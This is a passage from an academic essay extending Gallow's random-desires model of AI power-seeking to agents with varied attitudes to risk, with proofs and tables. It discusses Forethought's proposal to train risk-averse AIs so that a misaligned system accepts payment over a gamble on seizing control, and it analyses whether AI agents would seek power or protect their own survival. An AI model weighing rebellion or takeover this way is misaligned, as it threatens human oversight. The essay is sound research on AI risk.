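Developers might also choose an AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power. The idea is that a system with bad goals would then accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on seizing control.

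The recommended target is constant absolute risk aversion, with utility u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth of w dollars. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows but never reaches it. If the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing, rebelling has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. If it also thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought puts the equivalent wage at around 10 cents a day.

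This is the curved-utility kind of risk aversion, and the system is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. A risk function would not have the same effect. Suppose a system values resources linearly and has r(p) = p². Rebelling is then worth 0.25 of the universe, and a 51 percent chance of x is worth 0.2601x, so humans would have to offer more than 96 percent of the universe, compared with 98 percent for a risk-neutral system. Even if payment were certain, the cautious system would require a quarter of the universe. Reaching a deal with a small offer depends on utility levelling off, which pessimism about gambles doesn't cause.

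To tell the two apart, we can offer each agent a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100, and then between a sure 40 cents and a coin flip for $1. The CARA agent values the first flip at about $38 and the second at almost 50 cents, so it declines the first and accepts the second. The agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² values them at $25 and 25 cents, so it declines both.

In the random-desires model, then, the proposal would change the distribution of desires and leave r unchanged. Forethought makes the same point in its own terms. A rational system that valued only paperclips, and valued each one equally, could not also be averse to risk in resources if it knew that resources convert into paperclips at a steady rate. Forethought conjectures that training for risk aversion would therefore change what the system ultimately values. The agent would then tend to assign related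 values to worlds in which it has similar wealth, which independent sampling excludes.

Early evidence on whether the training works comes from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, in which Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a character with CARA preferences and trained four open models to behave as though they were always given the description. They then varied the test format, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words or having the model act through a software tool. On these variations, the best-trained versions of two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, against 46 to 57 percent for versions trained directly on the original test format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on gambles close to the point of indifference. These were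 hypothetical choices by fairly small models, and they are very different from a real opportunity to take over.

### Exploitation and selection

Some people would say that drawing a risk function at random is pointless, because any sufficiently capable agent will end up with r(p) = p. Tarsney, who calls expected utility maximization "undeniably a substantive assumption", attributes one argument for this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky: agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses, and training or competition penalizes sure losses, so enough optimization should leave only agents that can be represented as expected utility maximizers.

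The Allais agent from earlier shows how a sure loss might arise. It has an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and otherwise it faces a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before it learns which case it is in, it would pay a small fee to replace the gamble with a certain $1 million. If the 11 percent case then comes up, it prefers the gamble and pays a second fee to get it back. Whatever happens, it has paid at least one fee and is otherwise where it would have been without trading.

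That only works on an agent that doesn't think ahead. A sophisticated chooser refuses the first trade, but it can still pay to remove a later choice and end up with a million minus the fee when it could have had the million for nothing. A resolute chooser avoids that loss as well. So pressure against sure losses could produce agents that stick to their plans without changing their risk functions.

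Tarsney is sceptical of the selection argument and points to critical appraisals by Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley argues that the theorems usually cited for it do not show that an agent must maximize expected utility or be open to a sure loss. The theorems connect expected utility with certain axioms, and showing that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off takes a further argument. Bales argues that we cannot infer from an agent's avoiding exploitation that it will behave like an expected utility maximizer. The selection step is also doubtful in practice, because training only penalizes losses that occur in training, and an agent may seldom meet a trader who knows its risk function and offers the sequence of deals needed to exploit it.

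*Risk-Averse AIs* lists as an advantage of CARA that such agents satisfy the expected utility axioms and are immune to the usual money pumps, unlike rank-dependent agents such as Buchak's. Thornley's two positions are consistent, because one can think that immunity makes an attitude more stable without thinking that every capable agent must acquire such an attitude. The example also limits what the exploitation argument could establish, since an agent that prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe is as safe from money pumps as a risk-neutral one. At most, the argument fixes r, and it leaves the desires as varied as before.

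Selection could explain the trend toward neutrality in newer language models, but so could improvement at arithmetic, and Opus 5 doesn't follow the trend. If there is selection pressure toward neutrality but it is incomplete, it makes sense to draw risk functions that cluster around the diagonal, like the curves through 99 sorted points. Returning to a model that draws only desires makes sense only if the pressure is complete.

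## Choosing between two acts

An expected utility maximizer with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This pairwise neutrality may or may not hold when agents also differ in their attitudes to risk, depending on which part of the proof relies on expected utility.

### Where Gallow's proof uses linearity

The proof starts by subtracting μ from every desire. The shifted desires, D̂(W) = D(W) − μ, are symmetric around zero, and both expected utility maximizers and REU agents make the same choices with them as with the original desires.

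Gallow then takes the difference Z between the expected utilities of two acts, A and B:

Z = c₁D̂(W₁) + c₂D̂(W₂) + … + c_N D̂(W_N), where cⱼ = P_A(Wⱼ) − P_B(Wⱼ)

The agent prefers A if Z is positive and B if Z is negative. Gallow uses characteristic functions to show that the two preferences are equally likely. The characteristic function of a random quantity X is the average value of e^(itX), where i is the square root of −1 and t can be any real number. It is real for every t exactly when X is symmetric around zero, so each shifted desire has a real characteristic function, and multiplying the desire by a constant keeps the function real. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions. A product of real functions is real, so Z is symmetric around zero and is as likely to be positive as negative.

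Linearity enters with the coefficients cⱼ, which depend on the two acts and not on what the agent wants. Under REU they also depend on how the agent ranks the worlds. Suppose A leads to one world for certain and B is a coin flip between two others, and let a, b and c be the agent's values for the three worlds. With r(p) = p², the flip is worth ¾ of the lower of b and c plus ¼ of the higher, so

Z = a − (b + c)/2 + ¼|b − c|

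Reversing all the desires changes the sign of the first two terms but not of the last, which always favours the sure act. For example, let μ be 50, let the sure world be worth 40, and let the flip be between worlds worth 0 and 100. The cautious agent values the flip at 25 and takes the sure world. If we reflect every desire around μ, the sure world is worth 60 and the flip is still between 0 and 100, so the agent takes the sure world again. An expected utility maximizer values the flip at 50 both times, so it takes the flip before the reflection and the sure world after it.

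This example also suggests a shorter proof of Gallow's result. A random draw is as likely to produce the desires D as their reflection, 2μ − D. Under expected utility, reflection turns Z into −Z, so for every set of desires that favours A there is an equally probable set that favours B. This proof requires only that reflecting all the desires together leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the desires need not be independent. Correlated normal desires with a common mean meet that condition. The Gaussian process that Gallow's commenter proposed, with the same mean for every world, would therefore preserve pairwise neutrality even though it gives similar worlds similar values.

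### Reflecting the risk function as well

The extension to REU below is a new derivation, although its main algebraic step has published counterparts.

Let W₁ to Wₙ be an act's possible worlds, ordered from worst to best, and let q be the probability of getting at least Wⱼ₊₁. An REU agent gives the step from Wⱼ up to Wⱼ₊₁ the weight r(q). Reversing the sign of every shifted desire reverses the order of the worlds, so the step now goes from Wⱼ₊₁ up to Wⱼ, and the probability of getting at least Wⱼ is 1 − q. The step's weight is now r(1−q), which equals 1 − r̄(q), where r̄ is the dual of r, defined by r̄(q) = 1 − r(1−q).

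The REU of the act with reversed desires is therefore −D̂(Wₙ), the value of the new worst world, plus the sum of [1 − r̄(q)] times the size of each step. The steps add up to D̂(Wₙ) − D̂(W₁), so the expression simplifies to

−[D̂(W₁) + the sum of r̄(q) times the size of each step]

The bracketed expression is the act's REU under the original desires and the dual risk function r̄. Reversing the desires while keeping r therefore gives minus this REU, so an agent with reversed desires and risk function r prefers A to B exactly when an agent with the original desires and r̄ prefers B to A.

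For two outcomes, the same expression appears in a footnote of Buchak's. If the outcome with probability p is the worse of the two, its weight is 1 − r(1−p) instead of r(p), and she notes that the two valuations need not agree. Insurance mathematicians also use this expression. They value risks with a formula of the same form as REU, with a "distortion function" g in place of r, and *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) defines the dual of g as 1 − g(1−q). In *Distortion risk measures of sums of two counter-monotonic risks*, Huang (2025) considers two symmetric risks that move in perfectly opposite directions. Under certain conditions, the value of their sum under g is the value of one under g plus the value of the other under the dual. The proof reflects one of the risks around its median and replaces g with its dual. Huang reflects the outcomes of a single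 risk rather than an agent's desires for every world, but the weights change in the same way.

Since random desires and their reflections are equally likely, it follows that

Pr(A beats B under r) = Pr(B beats A under r̄)

This holds for any two acts, in small worlds and grand worlds. If the acts have different distributions over worlds, a tie has probability zero, as it does under expected utility. For a given ranking of the worlds, the difference in REU is a weighted sum of the desires. Because r is increasing, the weights are all zero only if both acts give the same chance of reaching each level, and then their distributions are the same.

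So if r and r̄ are equally likely, random agents are as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. In the numerical example, the cautious agent with values 40, 0 and 100 took the sure world. Its mirror image, which has the dual risk function and the reflected values 60, 100 and 0, values the flip at 75 and takes it.

The argument assumes that attitudes to risk are independent of desires. Suppose instead that half the agents are cautious and half are bold, and that the cautious ones are those who see a wide gap in value between the two worlds in the coin flip. Caution then lowers the value of the flip for cautious agents by more than boldness raises it for bold ones, so agents choose the sure act more than half the time.

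The result also assumes that desires are symmetric around μ. If we draw the three values from an exponential distribution, most worlds are fairly poor and a few are very good. The sure world then beats the coin flip with probability (2/3)/(1 + w), where w is the weight the agent gives to the better world. This is 44 percent under expected utility (w = ½), 53 percent for the cautious agent with r(p) = p² (w = ¼), and 38 percent for the bold agent with the dual of that function (w = ¾). An equal mix of cautious and bold agents gives about 46 percent. The exponential draws satisfy Tarsney's permutation symmetry, since swapping the values of two worlds leaves the probabilities unchanged. So that symmetry alone doesn't imply pairwise neutrality, even for expected utility maximizers.

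### Risk functions that are their own duals

Some risk functions are equal to their duals. If everyone has such a function, A beats B exactly as often as B beats A, and we don't need a mixture of cautious and bold agents. One family of examples is

r(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1−p)^g), with g > 0

Replacing p with 1 − p exchanges the two terms in the denominator, so r(p) and r(1−p) add up to 1, which means that r is its own dual. With g = 1 the agent maximizes expected utility. With g = ½, a 10 percent chance gets a weight of 0.25 and a 90 percent chance a weight of 0.75, so the agent is bold about unlikely gains and cautious about likely ones. With g = 2 the pattern reverses, with weights of about 0.012 and 0.988.

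A population in which every agent has g = ½ contains no expected utility maximizers and still satisfies pairwise neutrality. Its members sometimes choose differently from expected utility maximizers. Offered a world worth 20 for certain or a 10 percent chance of 100 (and otherwise 0), an expected utility maximizer values the gamble at 10 and takes the sure world. An agent with g = ½ values the gamble at 25 and takes it. Across all the desires we might draw, these differences favour each act equally often.

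A more extreme case comes from Easwaran, who allows decision weights to be infinite. One of his risk functions, tan(π(p − ½)), rises from minus infinity to plus infinity and is symmetric about p = ½. An agent with this function gives overriding importance to the best and worst outcomes, and considers intermediate outcomes only when two gambles agree on both extremes. In his example, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 0 and an equal three-way chance of 2, x or 0 when x = 1, as an expected utility maximizer would be. But suppose one gamble gives a ⅓ chance of 2, and the other a ¼ chance of 2 and a ¼ chance of x, with 0 otherwise. The agent is then indifferent when x is about 0.845, whereas an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent at ⅔. The agent therefore leans toward the gamble with the better chance of the top prize, which shows that symmetry about ½ doesn't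 make an agent risk-neutral about every gamble.

This rule does not rank two acts when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome. Suppose the choice is between a sure world and a coin flip between two others. The sure world ranks above both others a third of the time, below both a third of the time, and between them a third of the time. The rule ranks the acts only in the first two cases, so each act has the same chance of being preferred, but that chance is one third rather than one half.

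Self-duality has a natural interpretation in prospect theory, which uses one weighting function for gains, ω⁺, and another for losses, ω⁻. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) gives the condition for replacing both with a single weighting rule: ω⁻(p) + ω⁺(1−p) = 1 for every p. This means the loss function must be the dual of the gain function. The two functions can still differ, but if they are also the same, that function is its own dual. A self-dual agent therefore weights the chance of a loss as it would weight the same chance of a gain.

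### A sure world against a coin flip

To see how large the effect of caution can be, return to the sure world and the coin flip, with normally sampled desires. Let w = r(½), the weight on the better world. The flip is worth

(b + c)/2 + (w − ½)|b − c|

The agent therefore chooses the sure act when a − (b + c)/2 is greater than (w − ½)|b − c|. The left side has variance σ² + σ²/2 = 3σ²/2, while b − c has variance 2σ². The sum and difference of two independent normal draws with the same variance are independent, so the two sides of the inequality are independent.

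Dividing each quantity by its standard deviation gives two independent standard normal variables, x and y, and the condition becomes

x > [(2w − 1)/√3]·|y|

Now plot |y| along the horizontal axis and x along the vertical axis. Two independent standard normal variables have no preferred direction, so the line from the origin to the point is equally likely to make any angle between −90 and 90 degrees. The sure act wins if this angle is larger than the angle whose tangent is (2w − 1)/√3. Measuring angles in radians, we get

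Pr(sure act wins) = ½ + arctan((1 − 2w)/√3)/π

| Weight w on the better world | An agent with this weight | Probability of preferring the sure act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Looks only at the worst outcome | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | r(p) = p² | 0.589 |
| 0.5 | Expected utility, or any self-dual r | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | The dual of p² | 0.411 |
| 1 | Looks only at the best outcome | 0.333 |

An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome rejects the sure act only if it leads to the worst of the three worlds, which happens a third of the time. So even the most cautious agent has at most a two-thirds chance of choosing the sure act over a coin flip between the other two worlds.

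For a population that leans toward caution, the probability falls between these values. If three quarters of agents have r(p) = p² and the rest have its dual, agents prefer the sure act 54.5 percent of the time. For a more realistic degree of caution, we can use Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, in which the median value people gave to an even chance of $100 was $36. If they valued each dollar equally, then w = 0.36 and the probability of preferring the sure act is about 55 percent.

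The result also shows that the family of powers is biased towards the sure act. If r is equally likely to be p² or √p, the sure act wins 0.589 of the time under p² and 0.425 under √p, an average of about 0.507. With p⁵ and ⁵√p, the average is about 0.515.

The formula extends to a gamble that gives world b probability p and world c probability 1 − p. Half the time b is the better world and gets the weight r(p), and half the time c is better and gets r(1−p). Within each half, the argument about angles works as before, so

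Pr(sure act wins) = ½ + [arctan((1 − 2r(p))/√3) + arctan((1 − 2r(1−p))/√3)]/(2π)

The two arctangents cancel only if r(p) + r(1−p) = 1. So if every agent has the same risk function and desires are normally sampled, pairwise neutrality holds for all decisions only if that function is its own dual. In a mixed population, neutrality can also hold because the biases of different agents cancel.

Gambles with unequal probabilities can also reverse or reduce a bias. For the mixture of p² and √p, the sure act beats a gamble with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 about 49.2 percent of the time. For Kahneman and Tversky's median answers, where a 5 percent chance of $100 was worth $14 and a 95 percent chance was worth $78, the sure act beats a gamble with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95 only 51.3 percent of the time. It would win about 52.7 percent of the time without the extra weight on the unlikely world when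 that world is the better one, so this extra weight offsets about half the effect of the reduced weight on the likely world.

### The average penalty for leaving things to chance

Caution lowers the average value of a gamble, and for r(p) = p² the size of the reduction has a simple formula. Such an agent values an act at the expected lower of two independent draws from it. The probability that both draws give the same world is the sum of the squared probabilities, ‖P‖². In that case the lower value is just the value of that world, which averages μ. If the draws give different worlds, the lower of two normally sampled values averages μ − σ/√π. Putting the cases together, the average REU of an act is

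μ − (σ/√π)(1 − ‖P‖²)

A sure act has ‖P‖² = 1 and no penalty. The average penalty is about 0.28σ for a coin flip and 0.42σ for an even chance among four worlds. It approaches 0.56σ as the act spreads its probability more widely. For an agent with the dual function, the penalty becomes a bonus of the same size.

Gallow used ‖P‖ to measure how much an act leaves to chance because σ‖P‖ is the standard deviation of the act's expected utility. The penalty also depends on ‖P‖, because ‖P‖² is the chance that two draws from the act land in the same world. When that chance is high, averaging over the act's worlds cancels out little of the variation in desires, so its expected utility varies widely. The penalty is also smaller, because a cautious agent looks at the lower of the two draws, and they are often the same. So ‖P‖ affects only the spread of an act's value under expected utility, but it also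 affects the average under r(p) = p².

The formula doesn't depend much on the normal distribution. If desires are drawn independently from another distribution, we replace σ/√π with half the average gap between two values drawn from it. The formula also extends to agents with r(p) = p³, who value an act at the expected lowest of three draws. Any three numbers form three pairs, and the lower numbers of those pairs add up to twice the lowest of the three plus the middle one. If the distribution of desires is symmetric, the middle one averages μ, so the lowest of three draws is on average 1.5 times as far below μ as the lower of two, and the penalty for p³ is 1.5 times the penalty for p². For p⁴, the penalty no longer depends on ‖P‖ alone.

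The penalty can matter a good deal when one of the acts is sure. An agent with r(p) = p² and normally sampled desires prefers the sure act to a coin flip between two worlds 59 percent of the time, and to an even chance among four worlds about 65 percent of the time. If the other act spreads its probability over a very large number of worlds, individual likes and dislikes nearly average out, and almost every such agent values it at about μ − 0.56σ. The agent then prefers the sure act if its world is worth more than that, which happens about 71 percent of the time. An agent with the dual function prefers the diffuse act about 71 percent of the time.

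But a lower average doesn't always make an act less likely to be chosen. In a small-world decision, the sure act might lead to one of the coin flip's two possible worlds. The flip still has an average penalty of 0.28σ, but the agent prefers the sure act exactly when its world is the better of the two, so each act is chosen half the time whatever the risk function. Attitudes to risk also don't affect the chances in a choice between two coin flips over four separate worlds. Both flips have the same penalty, and swapping the values of their worlds would swap which one the agent prefers, so each is chosen half the time.

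The 71 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary decisions, because few real acts settle which complete world will come about. Suppose one act makes 100 worlds equally likely and another makes 10,000 worlds equally likely. The second leaves much more to chance, but its average penalty under r(p) = p² is only about 0.006σ larger. The difference between the two acts' REUs has a standard deviation of about 0.11σ, so the agent's particular desires usually determine which act it prefers, and it prefers the first about 52 percent of the time. Gallow suggests that an agent's survival might make history less predictable. If so, cautious agents as a group would tend toward ending their own lives and bold agents toward protecting theirs, but the tendency would be slight when both futures leave a great deal to chance.

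## Choosing among three or more acts

With two acts, the agent chooses the one it prefers, so pairwise neutrality gives each act a one-half chance of being chosen. With three acts, the agent chooses an act only if it prefers that act to both of the others. Pairwise neutrality doesn't determine how often this happens, because it only fixes how often an act is preferred to each rival separately.

### Why even odds in each pair are not enough

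Suppose that act A is worth either 3 more or 3 less than μ, B either 2 more or 2 less, and C either 1 more or 1 less. Each act's two values are equally likely, and the three acts are independent. A is better than both B and C when it is worth more than μ, which happens half the time, and worse than both otherwise. B is also better than C half the time, so in any pair, each act is equally likely to be the better one. But among all three, A is the best act half the time and the worst half the time. B is best only if A turns out badly and B turns out well, which happens a quarter of the time, and C is best in the remaining quarter.

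Evans, Rivest and Stark (2019), in *Leading the field*, get the same odds for three workers who are equally fast on average but differ in how much their times vary. They start with the puzzle of why the schools with the highest average test scores are often small, even if all schools draw their pupils from the same population. An average over fewer pupils varies more, so small schools are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom. They also show a result for independent quantities that are symmetric around a common centre. If, for every distance, one quantity is at least as likely as another to fall further than that from the centre, it is also at least as likely to be the largest of the group.

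### Gallow's proof and how to repair it

Gallow's Proposition 4 gives the probability that an act is best in a grand-world decision with normally sampled desires. The expected utility of each act Aᵢ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ‖Pᵢ‖, and different acts have independent expected utilities because they lead to different worlds. Suppose A₁'s expected utility is x of its own standard deviations above μ, where x may be negative. A₁ then beats Aᵢ with probability Φ(x‖P₁‖/‖Pᵢ‖), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probability that A₁ is best is the product of these probabilities over all its rivals, averaged over the standard normal distribution of x.

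Gallow argues that increasing ‖P₁‖ while the other acts stay the same raises every factor in the product, and therefore the average. This is true when x is positive, but when x is negative, a larger ‖P₁‖ moves the act further below μ and lowers every factor. The argument as stated would also apply to a choice between two acts, but in that case the probability stays at one half, by Proposition 3.

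The conclusion is nevertheless right for three or more acts. Evans and colleagues prove it by weighing each positive x against the corresponding negative one, and with three acts the algebra is short. For a positive x, let q₂ and q₃ be A₁'s chances of beating its two rivals. Both are above one half. At −x, the chances are 1 − q₂ and 1 − q₃. Since x and −x are equally likely, what matters is the sum

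q₂q₃ + (1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) = 1 − q₂ − q₃ + 2q₂q₃

If q₂ rises slightly, this sum rises by 2q₃ − 1 times as much, which is positive because q₃ is above one half, and the same holds for a rise in q₃. So a larger ‖P₁‖ helps at x more than it hurts at −x, because an act worth less than μ would probably have lost to one of its rivals anyway. With two acts, the sum is q₂ + (1 − q₂) = 1 whatever the spread, so the gain and the loss cancel. With more than three acts, the sum still rises, because the product of the other q's is larger than the product of their complements.

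For three acts there is also an exact formula. If a, b and c are the acts' values of ‖P‖, the first act is best with probability

arccos(−a² / √((a² + b²)(a² + c²))) / 2π

This gives 38 percent for a sure act, 33 percent for a coin flip between two worlds and 29 percent for an even chance among four worlds, the same figures as in Gallow's illustration.

### Adding attitudes to risk

The calculations from here on are new. In a grand-world choice between one sure act and two coin flips, the outcomes are five different worlds, and the agent's desires for them are drawn from a normal distribution. Under expected utility, the formula gives a probability of arccos(−2/3)/2π, or about 0.366, that the agent chooses the sure act, compared with one third if the agent chose at random.

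Now suppose the agent looks only at the worst outcome of each act, which is the limit of the risk function r(p) = pᵏ as k grows. Let v be the probability that a newly drawn world is better than the one the sure act leads to. A coin flip beats the sure act only if both of its worlds are better, which has probability v², so the sure act beats both flips with probability (1 − v²)². Since v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this probability averages 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15. If the agent looks only at the best outcome, which is the limit of the dual of r, the sure act wins only if it leads to the best of all five worlds, which has probability 1/5.

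When the alternatives to the sure act are three coin flips instead of two, the worst-case agent chooses the sure act with probability 1 − 1 + 3/5 − 1/7 = 16/35, and the best-case agent chooses it with probability 1/7. The table also includes results for r(p) = p² and its dual, computed by numerical integration.

| Agents | Sure act against two flips | Sure act against three flips |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome only | 0.533 | 0.457 |
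| r(p) = p² | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| Expected utility | 0.366 | 0.299 |
| Dual of p² | 0.276 | 0.214 |
| Best outcome only | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| Half worst-case, half best-case | 0.367 | 0.300 |
| Half p², half its dual | 0.366 | 0.299 |
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Caution strengthens the tendency to leave less to chance. The sure act's value has a wider spread than a flip's, and for a cautious agent it also has a higher average, since the sure act averages μ and a flip averages less. For a bold agent, the sure act still has the wider spread but has the lower average, so the two effects work against each other. Only a little boldness is needed before the lower average outweighs the wider spread. Against two flips, the sure act's chance of being chosen falls below a third once r(½), the agent's weight on the better world, exceeds about 0.59.

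In the even mixtures, the effects of caution and boldness nearly cancel. Against two flips, the worst-case agents raise the chance that the sure act is chosen by 0.167 relative to expected utility, and the best-case agents lower it by 0.166. A population that leans toward caution would show a stronger tendency toward the sure act than Gallow found. For example, if three quarters of agents have r(p) = p² and the rest have its dual, they choose the sure act about 41 percent of the time.

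I would not read much into how closely the mixtures match expected utility. These are only two decisions, and in both, all the sure act's rivals are equally risky. Evans and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that the match holds more generally. It requires values that are symmetric around a common centre, which excludes an agent with r(p) = p², who values a sure act and a coin flip around different centres. In an even mixture of r and its dual, every act's value is again symmetric around μ, but the values of the two flips are now correlated, because a bold agent tends to value both highly, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of dependence.

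It does cover agents whose risk function is its own dual. Their values for different acts are symmetric around μ and, in a grand-world decision, independent. Such a risk function also gives each world of a coin flip a weight of one half, so the figures of 0.366 and 0.299 hold unchanged for these agents.

### A fair mixture that favours the riskiest act

The tendency can fail when the acts differ more in how much they leave to chance. In this example, the sure act and one coin flip stay as they are, and the third act is an even lottery over some number of worlds. By Proposition 4, the agent should become less likely to choose the third act as the number of worlds in the lottery increases. The table gives the probability that the third act is best.

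| Worlds in the third act | Expected utility | Half worst-case, half best-case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.348 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.292 | 0.338 |
| 20 | 0.260 | 0.439 |

In the mixed population, the probability of choosing the third act, the lottery, falls at first and then rises as the lottery gains worlds. With 20 worlds, it is the most popular of the three acts, although it leaves the most to chance and the population isn't weighted toward bold agents. The cautious agents choose it 23 percent of the time when it has two worlds and 1 percent of the time when it has 20, a drop of about 22 points that can't get much larger. Over the same range, the best-case agents go from 40 percent to 87 percent, because 20 worlds give them 20 chances of something they love.

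So Proposition 4 does not extend to every population balanced between caution and boldness. However, this example uses the most extreme attitudes to risk. If half the agents have r(p) = p² and half have its dual, the probability of choosing the third act is 0.317 when it has two worlds and about 0.282 when it has a very large number. Under expected utility, the second figure would be 0.25. Agents with these moderate attitudes therefore still tend to leave less to chance, though the tendency is weaker. Which result is the better guide depends on how strong one expects attitudes to risk to be, and one can't determine that from ignorance of the agent.

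### The lower bound

Gallow's lower bound of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (Proposition 5) combines pairwise neutrality with the claim that an act that has beaten some of its rivals has at least an even chance of beating the next. That claim needs some justification. Let X be the expected utility of an act A, and let f(X) and g(X) be A's chances of beating two rivals, given X. Both chances go up with X. Now draw a second, independent value X′ from the same distribution. Whichever of the two is larger has the larger f and the larger g, so the product

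[f(X) − f(X′)] × [g(X) − g(X′)]

is never negative. Its average is twice the average of f(X)g(X) minus twice the average of f times the average of g. The average of f(X)g(X) is therefore at least as large as the product of the two averages. Since the rivals lead to different worlds, f(X)g(X) is the chance that A beats both of them given X. Each separate average is one half, so A beats both at least a quarter of the time. The same argument then applies to the next rival.

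In the example with values 3, 2 and 1 away from μ, act C is best exactly a quarter of the time, so the bound cannot be improved. Gallow requires continuous distributions, but the result is the same if each value varies slightly around those numbers. The proof needs grand worlds, because a small-world gamble can have no chance of being the best act.

Most of this argument still works for agents who share one risk function. Acts with different possible worlds still have independent values, so the chance that A is best is at least the product of its chances of beating each rival. But for a particular risk function, those chances may not be one half. If half the agents have risk function r and half have its dual, the chances average one half across the population, but the average of a product can be smaller than the product of the averages.

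That happens with the sure act, the coin flip and the lottery over 20 worlds:

| Agents | Sure act | Coin flip | Lottery over 20 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome only | 66.3% | 32.9% | 0.8% |
| Best outcome only | 4.3% | 8.7% | 87.0% |
| Half of each | 35.3% | 20.8% | 43.9% |
| Expected utility | 39.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% |

For a worst-case agent, the coin flip beats the sure act if both of the flip's worlds are better than the sure one, which has probability 1/3. In a few of these cases the flip still loses to the lottery, because all 20 of the lottery's worlds are better than the flip's worse world. Subtracting these cases gives the probability that the flip is best, 1/3 − 2/(22 × 23), or about 0.329. For a best-case agent, the flip is best if one of its two worlds is the best of all 23, which has probability 2/23, or about 0.087. The average of the two probabilities is about 0.208,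 which is below the bound of 0.25 for three acts, even though either act in any pair is equally likely to be preferred in this population.

The coin flip, a compromise between the sure act and the lottery, does badly because cautious agents mostly prefer the sure act and bold agents mostly prefer the lottery. Gallow's proof fails here because it assumes that an act that beats one alternative is more likely to beat the next. If we learn that an agent prefers the flip to the sure act, the odds that the agent is bold rise from even to two to one, since bold agents have that preference twice as often. A bold agent will probably prefer the lottery to the flip, so the flip's chance of beating the lottery falls from 50 percent to about 42 percent. The agent's preference for the flip over the sure act is also evidence that the agent likes the flip's possible outcomes, but the evidence that the agent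 is bold outweighs this.

For a sure act, a coin flip and an even lottery, the bound fails once the lottery has eight or more worlds. The failure can be much worse with other acts. Given a choice among a sure act, an even lottery over 100 worlds and an even lottery over 10,000, this population chooses the middle act only about 1 percent of the time, while expected utility maximizers would choose it about 27 percent of the time. We can bring the middle act's probability as close to zero as we like by spreading both lotteries over more worlds, and the second over far more than the first, so no positive lower bound holds for all symmetric populations, even with three acts.

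Populations with milder attitudes to risk choose the coin flip more often. When the options are the sure act, the flip and a lottery over a very large number of worlds, agents split between r(p) = p² and its dual choose the flip more than 28 percent of the time. Gallow's bound also holds in full if every agent's risk function is its own dual, because agents with any given risk function are then equally likely to prefer either act in a pair. If only some fraction of the population maximizes expected utility, the probability of choosing each act is still at least that fraction of Gallow's bound. For example, if half the agents maximize expected utility, the population chooses any given act out of three at least 12.5 percent of the time.

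There is also a more robust upper limit. An act can't be best more often than it beats any one of its rivals, so wherever pairwise neutrality holds, no act has more than an even chance of being chosen, however little it leaves to chance. This limit also holds in any population where r and its dual are equally likely. A population that leans toward caution can exceed it. For example, the worst-case agents choose the sure act over two coin flips 53 percent of the time.

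### What this means for Bostrom's list

Gallow doubts that cognitive enhancement leaves less to chance, and he has the same doubt about acquiring resources and developing technology. In a forum comment, he adds that even a foolproof plan to eliminate humans might leave more to chance than the alternatives, because its steps could depend on how humans respond.

This doubt is about which acts leave less to chance, and drawing attitudes to risk at random doesn't resolve it. If a plan to seize resources is less predictable than leaving things alone, cautious agents will be less drawn to it than expected utility maximizers are, and sufficiently bold agents will be more drawn to it. If the plan is more predictable, the reverse holds. A stronger tendency makes it more important to find out whether the plan is more or less predictable, but provides no evidence either way.

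Attitudes to risk bear on Gallow's remark that power-seeking plans are more numerous but less predictable. If he is right about their predictability, cautious agents have an additional reason to avoid them. Bold enough agents are drawn to unpredictability, so for them both the number of these plans and their unpredictability favour seeking power. An even mixture of cautious and bold agents could therefore contain a group that is unusually likely to seek power, even if the mixture as a whole looks much like a population of expected utility maximizers.

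Under expected utility, the tendency can persist even if every real act leaves an enormous amount to chance, because the odds depend on the ratios between the acts' values of ‖P‖ and not on how large those values are. Suppose one act makes 100 worlds equally likely and two others each make 10,000 worlds equally likely. The first act is best about 48 percent of the time, close to the upper limit of one half. Moderate attitudes to risk, such as r(p) = p² or its dual, change this figure by only a few percentage points, since all three acts carry almost the same average penalty or bonus. So if extinction did make the future far more predictable, the tendency could be fairly strong even among expected utility maximizers.

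The upper limit applies to each act separately, and many different acts could lead to the same kind of disaster, so it doesn't rule out Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. To infer that conclusion from this tendency, one would have to show that an AI system is likely enough to choose some act that leads to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a reason to doubt that a desire for power would lead that far. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people. Whether an AI system would care even that much depends on its desires, and its risk function doesn't settle it.

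Tarsney describes Gallow's case as primarily negative because it finds a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but doesn't claim to refute it. Random attitudes to risk don't supply the missing support for a tendency to leave less to chance. They also weaken the reassurance offered by Proposition 5, which guaranteed every act, including the harmless ones, a minimum chance of being chosen. In a sharply divided population, a harmless act of middling risk may have almost no chance of being chosen.

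## Keeping options open and gathering information

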